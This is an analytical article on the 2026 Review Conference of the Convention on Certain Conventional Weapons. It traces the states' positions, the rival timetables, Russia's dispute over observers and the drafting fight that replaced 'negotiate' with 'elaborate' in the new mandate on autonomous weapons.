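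### Discuss or negotiate

The Review Conference's preparatory committee met in the second week of September. In a video message to its opening meeting, the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, recalled the view of Guterres and the Red Cross president that the conference offered "the clearest path available" to treaty negotiations. Nearly all the delegates who spoke on autonomous weapons praised the CCW, but they disagreed about what it should do next.

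Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and said that "another deliberative mandate" would not settle the open questions. South Africa also asked for a negotiating mandate, but it shared the US preference for keeping the talks within the convention. Its delegate warned that having several forums would deepen divisions. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument within the CCW but was open to combining binding and political commitments, an idea that came up again on the last night of the conference.

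Russia said the GGE "should remain a forum for discussions", saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and wanted each state to decide how to keep human control over its weapons. India asked for enough time to continue deliberating and for states to share their national practices. China, Japan and South Korea wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. China welcomed the further development of rules in the CCW but did not ask for a treaty on this occasion.

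France and Britain stood between the two camps. France said the new mandate "could be a mandate for negotiations" but recognised that others disagreed, and offered to help find a text that could win consensus. Britain wanted to build on the elements and preserve the agreement behind them, but did not say whether the next stage should be a negotiation. Germany had signed a joint working paper with France, Belgium and Singapore. In practice, the Franco-British position gave opponents of a treaty considerable influence, because a government that puts consensus first must accept whatever the most reluctant state will allow.

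In this speech, the United States asked for a mandate of several years, with more sessions each year and subgroups of legal and technical experts. It also wanted states to voluntarily share information about how they apply the law to these weapons. The American delegate did not reject a treaty outright, and said the group would need enough time and resources "regardless of the words of a future mandate".

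Panama, by contrast, wanted less meeting time. Its delegate doubted that the meetings were worth their cost if the GGE could not negotiate, and proposed cutting them in that case to five days at most. Panama also suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention, an option from the joint paper by France, Germany and their partners. Under that article, a majority can open a conference on a new protocol, so neither Russia nor the United States could prevent one, but adopting the protocol would still take consensus.

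### Rival timetables

By mid-October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiations on a new protocol. According to Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, a group would meet for 25 days in 2027, more than double the GGE's yearly time, and send a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. The seven wanted negotiators to start from the elements agreed in September and did not list any weapons to ban.

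Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible for autonomous weapons, proposed a slower timetable on 23 October. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that his plan allowed for 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. Schialer began closed consultations with the missions in Geneva on 28 October.

The United States answered in a working paper dated 4 November, which Edwards (2026) quotes in the Newsweek article *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*.

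| Proposal | Result sought | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven states, October | Draft of a binding protocol | 25 days, all in 2027 |
| Schialer, 23 October | Draft of a binding protocol | 30 days, in 2027 and 2028 |
| United States, 4 November | Non-binding instrument | Five more years of work by the expert group |

### The fourth resolution

While Schialer was consulting, the General Assembly took up autonomous weapons again. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had hoped for a First Committee resolution that would reaffirm the urgency of starting negotiations. Løvold reports that 163 countries voted for the new resolution on 29 October.

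That was seven more than in the 2025 committee vote, two more than in 2024 and one fewer than in 2023. Support for these resolutions has therefore been very stable, even though their wording and the American vote have changed. The total includes only votes in favour, so it does not show how the United States voted. As in earlier years, it is a poor measure of support for a treaty.

The full Assembly, which has the final say, voted on each of the three earlier resolutions in December.

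### The American case for five more years

Washington argued in the November paper that states could adopt its proposed non-binding rules faster than a treaty and update them more easily as technology and military practice changed. It also wanted to avoid separate legal regimes that would apply only to the countries that ratified a new agreement.

The argument about speed fits poorly with a five-year schedule. The seven states had proposed drafting a binding protocol in one year, and Schialer had proposed two. A non-binding document saves the time governments need to ratify a treaty. But CCW parties would need consensus to adopt either kind of document, and probably to revise it, so a single state could delay either one.

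The objection to separate regimes also applies to the CCW itself, since states choose which of its protocols to accept. In 2011 the United States asked the parties to adopt a protocol on cluster munitions even though a treaty on those weapons already existed. The American concern makes more sense for joint operations, where allies bound by different rules have to fight together, though states have dealt with that problem before.

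The United States also wrote that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate or excessively injurious, or to need new prohibitions. This is a fair argument against a total ban, but it is less persuasive against all new rules, because the CCW's parties have often regulated weapons they did not consider unlawful in themselves. The incendiary weapons protocol limits how armies use such weapons near civilians, and the amended mines protocol lets them lay anti-personnel mines under certain conditions.

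According to the American paper, experience with autonomous functions shows that appropriate use can help forces follow the law and reduce the risk to civilians compared with weapons that lack them. The United States therefore argued that holding back responsible innovation would be "contrary to the humanitarian objectives and purposes of the CCW". It had been making a version of this argument since 2015. The examples it gave in 2024, Aegis and Phalanx, mostly shoot at missiles and aircraft. Their long record is good evidence against banning such defences but weak evidence about drones that search for people on land, the weapons that most worried treaty supporters.

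Autonomous weapons could also spread during those five years. Activists told the Associated Press in November that armed drones able to strike targets independently had already appeared in a few conflicts but were not yet widespread. If they are right, armies would already have bought the weapons and trained with them by the time a non-binding text was adopted at the end of 2031. The United States sees some advantage in that, because it wants rules to reflect what states have learned in practice. Its critics fear that the way armies had come to use the weapons would determine the rules before diplomats could agree on them.

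### The dispute over observers

The parties had to adopt an agenda before they could choose between these proposals, and Russia used that step to continue a long dispute over when observers may speak. Its main target was the European Union, which has attended as an observer since the First Review Conference opened in 1995. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that the EU had often used its speaking time to condemn the Russian war against Ukraine. All 27 EU members are also parties to the CCW, so each could still have condemned the war if the EU had been silenced.

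Chapter ten of the rules of procedure covers observers. Russia considers it vague and says it gives them no automatic right to speak in formal meetings. Reaching Critical Will reports that at the annual meeting in November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules only if each organisation spoke once, informally, after the states had finished the whole agenda, and "in a nonpoliticized manner". The parties met informally instead. They did the same at the 2025 annual meeting after another dispute about observers.

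In September 2026 Russia was more flexible. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026), a transcript of the preparatory committee's opening meeting, shows that Russia accepted the rules for that meeting only, on condition that observers keep to subjects they specialise in and accuse no state. The Russian delegate said the decision to confirm the rules would be "null and void" if observers ignored this condition. The chair, Ambassador Thöni of Switzerland, took note of the remarks and declared the rules confirmed.

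Two months later, on 12 and 13 November, the parties to the protocols on explosive remnants and on mines held their annual meetings. Russia now set stricter terms. It insisted that observers speak only in a single segment at the end of the day, and it wanted a guarantee that the whole segment would stop if any state complained of a political remark. Neither meeting adopted an agenda, so the states could not formally review what countries were doing about mines and unexploded shells.

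The United States opposed Russia's conditions, as did Britain, Panama and the EU's members. Ireland called them "a prospective veto" over what observers might say. Germany and others objected that a single delegation could overrule the president. The US stance was consistent with its earlier support for campaign groups' participation. Washington also had a practical interest in a working CCW, because every stalled meeting strengthens the case for moving the talks elsewhere.

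Under the consensus rule, the United States could only object. Many other international bodies settle procedural disputes by majority vote. The meeting that prepared the CCW's founding conference did so, and the CCW could in principle do the same. A vote limited to procedure would have ended the quarrel about observers and left the American veto over treaties intact. But states would then argue about what counts as procedure. Treaty supporters might well claim that a negotiating mandate does, which would threaten the veto Washington most wants to keep.

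The Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November. Arete News reported that Russia blocked the agenda at the first meeting, but the dispute did not stop the week's work. On Tuesday Pakistan told delegates they faced a decision that "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention".

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Early in the week, a clear majority supported Schialer's plan for a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states backed a one-year deadline. Delegations then bargained in closed meetings, where the text became weaker with almost every draft. Løvold gives the most detailed account of these drafts. He supports a treaty, and some of his reporting on individual delegations is second-hand, but the wording he quotes fits the Associated Press's description of the outcome.

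| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as a substitute for "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol"; then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
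| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By Thursday evening delegates had put the main parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. They had also changed the proposal so that the agreement would mostly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". This was close to the United States' request in September that the group keep clarifying how existing rules apply.

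Few delegates seemed to know what the "framework protocol" proposed on Friday meant, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached. The talks ran past their deadline that evening. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal and named Russia among the countries delaying the talks.

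During the night, treaty supporters gave up the word "protocol" and then any presumption that the result would be one. By two in the morning, the draft no longer committed anyone to a binding agreement, which was the most important legal concession. Russia still refused. The head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised them to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Other delegates suspected that this was a bargaining tactic to win concessions. Russia also reportedly objected to the words "prohibitions and restrictions", although both appear in the CCW's full title.

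By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The parties adopted that version. They have until 2028 to produce an instrument, and at a later meeting they will have to decide by consensus whether to make it a binding protocol.

The change of verb may matter less than the struggle over it suggests. In a 2019 resolution that Russia itself had sponsored, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted a binding treaty in 2024. But unlike the CCW's group, that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention and could vote if it failed to reach consensus.

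The new mandate still goes further than earlier CCW mandates. In 2021 the parties told the GGE to elaborate "possible measures", and in 2023 to formulate elements of an instrument. They have now asked for the instrument itself. The United States had resisted the word "instrument" in 2021 but accepted the new mandate.

### What Russia blocked and what the United States blocked

Løvold's headline blames the United States and Russia for the lack of legal rules, and ABC News reports that activists did the same. On the opening day, Le Poidevin (2026), in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, also expected both countries to resist binding negotiations, but their roles differed during the week.

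| Subject | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on observers | Blocked the agenda to obtain them | Opposed them |
| Mandate to negotiate a binding protocol | Opposed | Opposed, and proposed a non-binding instrument |
| Mandate to "negotiate" an instrument of open legal form | Refused | Not named as an objector in the final hours |
| "Prohibitions and restrictions" in the mandate | Reportedly refused | Not named as an objector in the final hours |
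| Five years for a non-binding instrument | Wanted further discussions | Proposed it but did not get it |

The United States shares responsibility for the failure to launch treaty negotiations. It had opposed them in writing two weeks earlier, and treaty supporters weakened the text partly to win its agreement. There is much less evidence that it was to blame for the last changes, since Løvold describes only Russia as refusing the two o'clock draft.

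That does not prove that the United States would have accepted the draft. In 2025 it had voted against a resolution partly because of the words "future negotiations", and it might have objected again if Russia had dropped its opposition. Because one objection is enough to block consensus, the United States did not need to say anything once Russia had refused, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it agreed with the draft or was letting Russia take the blame.

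The United States did not get everything it wanted either. The parties gave the work two years instead of five and did not rule out a binding result. Neither side can settle the legal form alone, because the United States can still refuse a protocol in 2028 and treaty supporters can refuse a non-binding text, as fifty states refused the cluster munitions protocol in 2011.

### Reactions, and the question of leaving

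Nakamitsu called the decision a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty. Guterres, who leaves office at the end of the year, had hoped for a binding agreement in 2026. The result also fell short of the Red Cross's call for a decision to start negotiating a new protocol. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was "moving faster than diplomacy". Brazil was one of the seven countries behind the October proposal.

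Campaigners were harsher. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said the delay put civilians at risk. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the outcome an "empty agreement" and blamed the consensus rule. "Empty" is accurate about obligations, because no government has to accept any new limit on its weapons as a result. It goes a little too far as a description of the whole outcome, since the parties set an end date and asked for an instrument, which they had never done before on this subject.

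Some treaty supporters had begun looking beyond the CCW before the conference ended. Løvold reported that Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, told a radio programme on 14 November that she did not expect Russia and the United States to accept legal limits in the CCW. She wanted governments, including Norway's, to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute wanted states to use every available route, inside and outside the CCW. After the decision, Løvold wrote that governments serious about the subject would now have to pursue rules outside the convention.

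These calls came from organisations, and only governments can convene a treaty conference. Norway did so for cluster munitions in 2007, after the CCW failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate. This time the parties have agreed on a mandate of sorts, which gives hesitant governments a reason to stay until 2028. Some of the strongest supporters of negotiations were also reluctant to leave the CCW. South Africa, whose ambassador chaired the conference that banned landmines in 1997, told the preparatory committee in September that the CCW remained "the most appropriate and credible framework".
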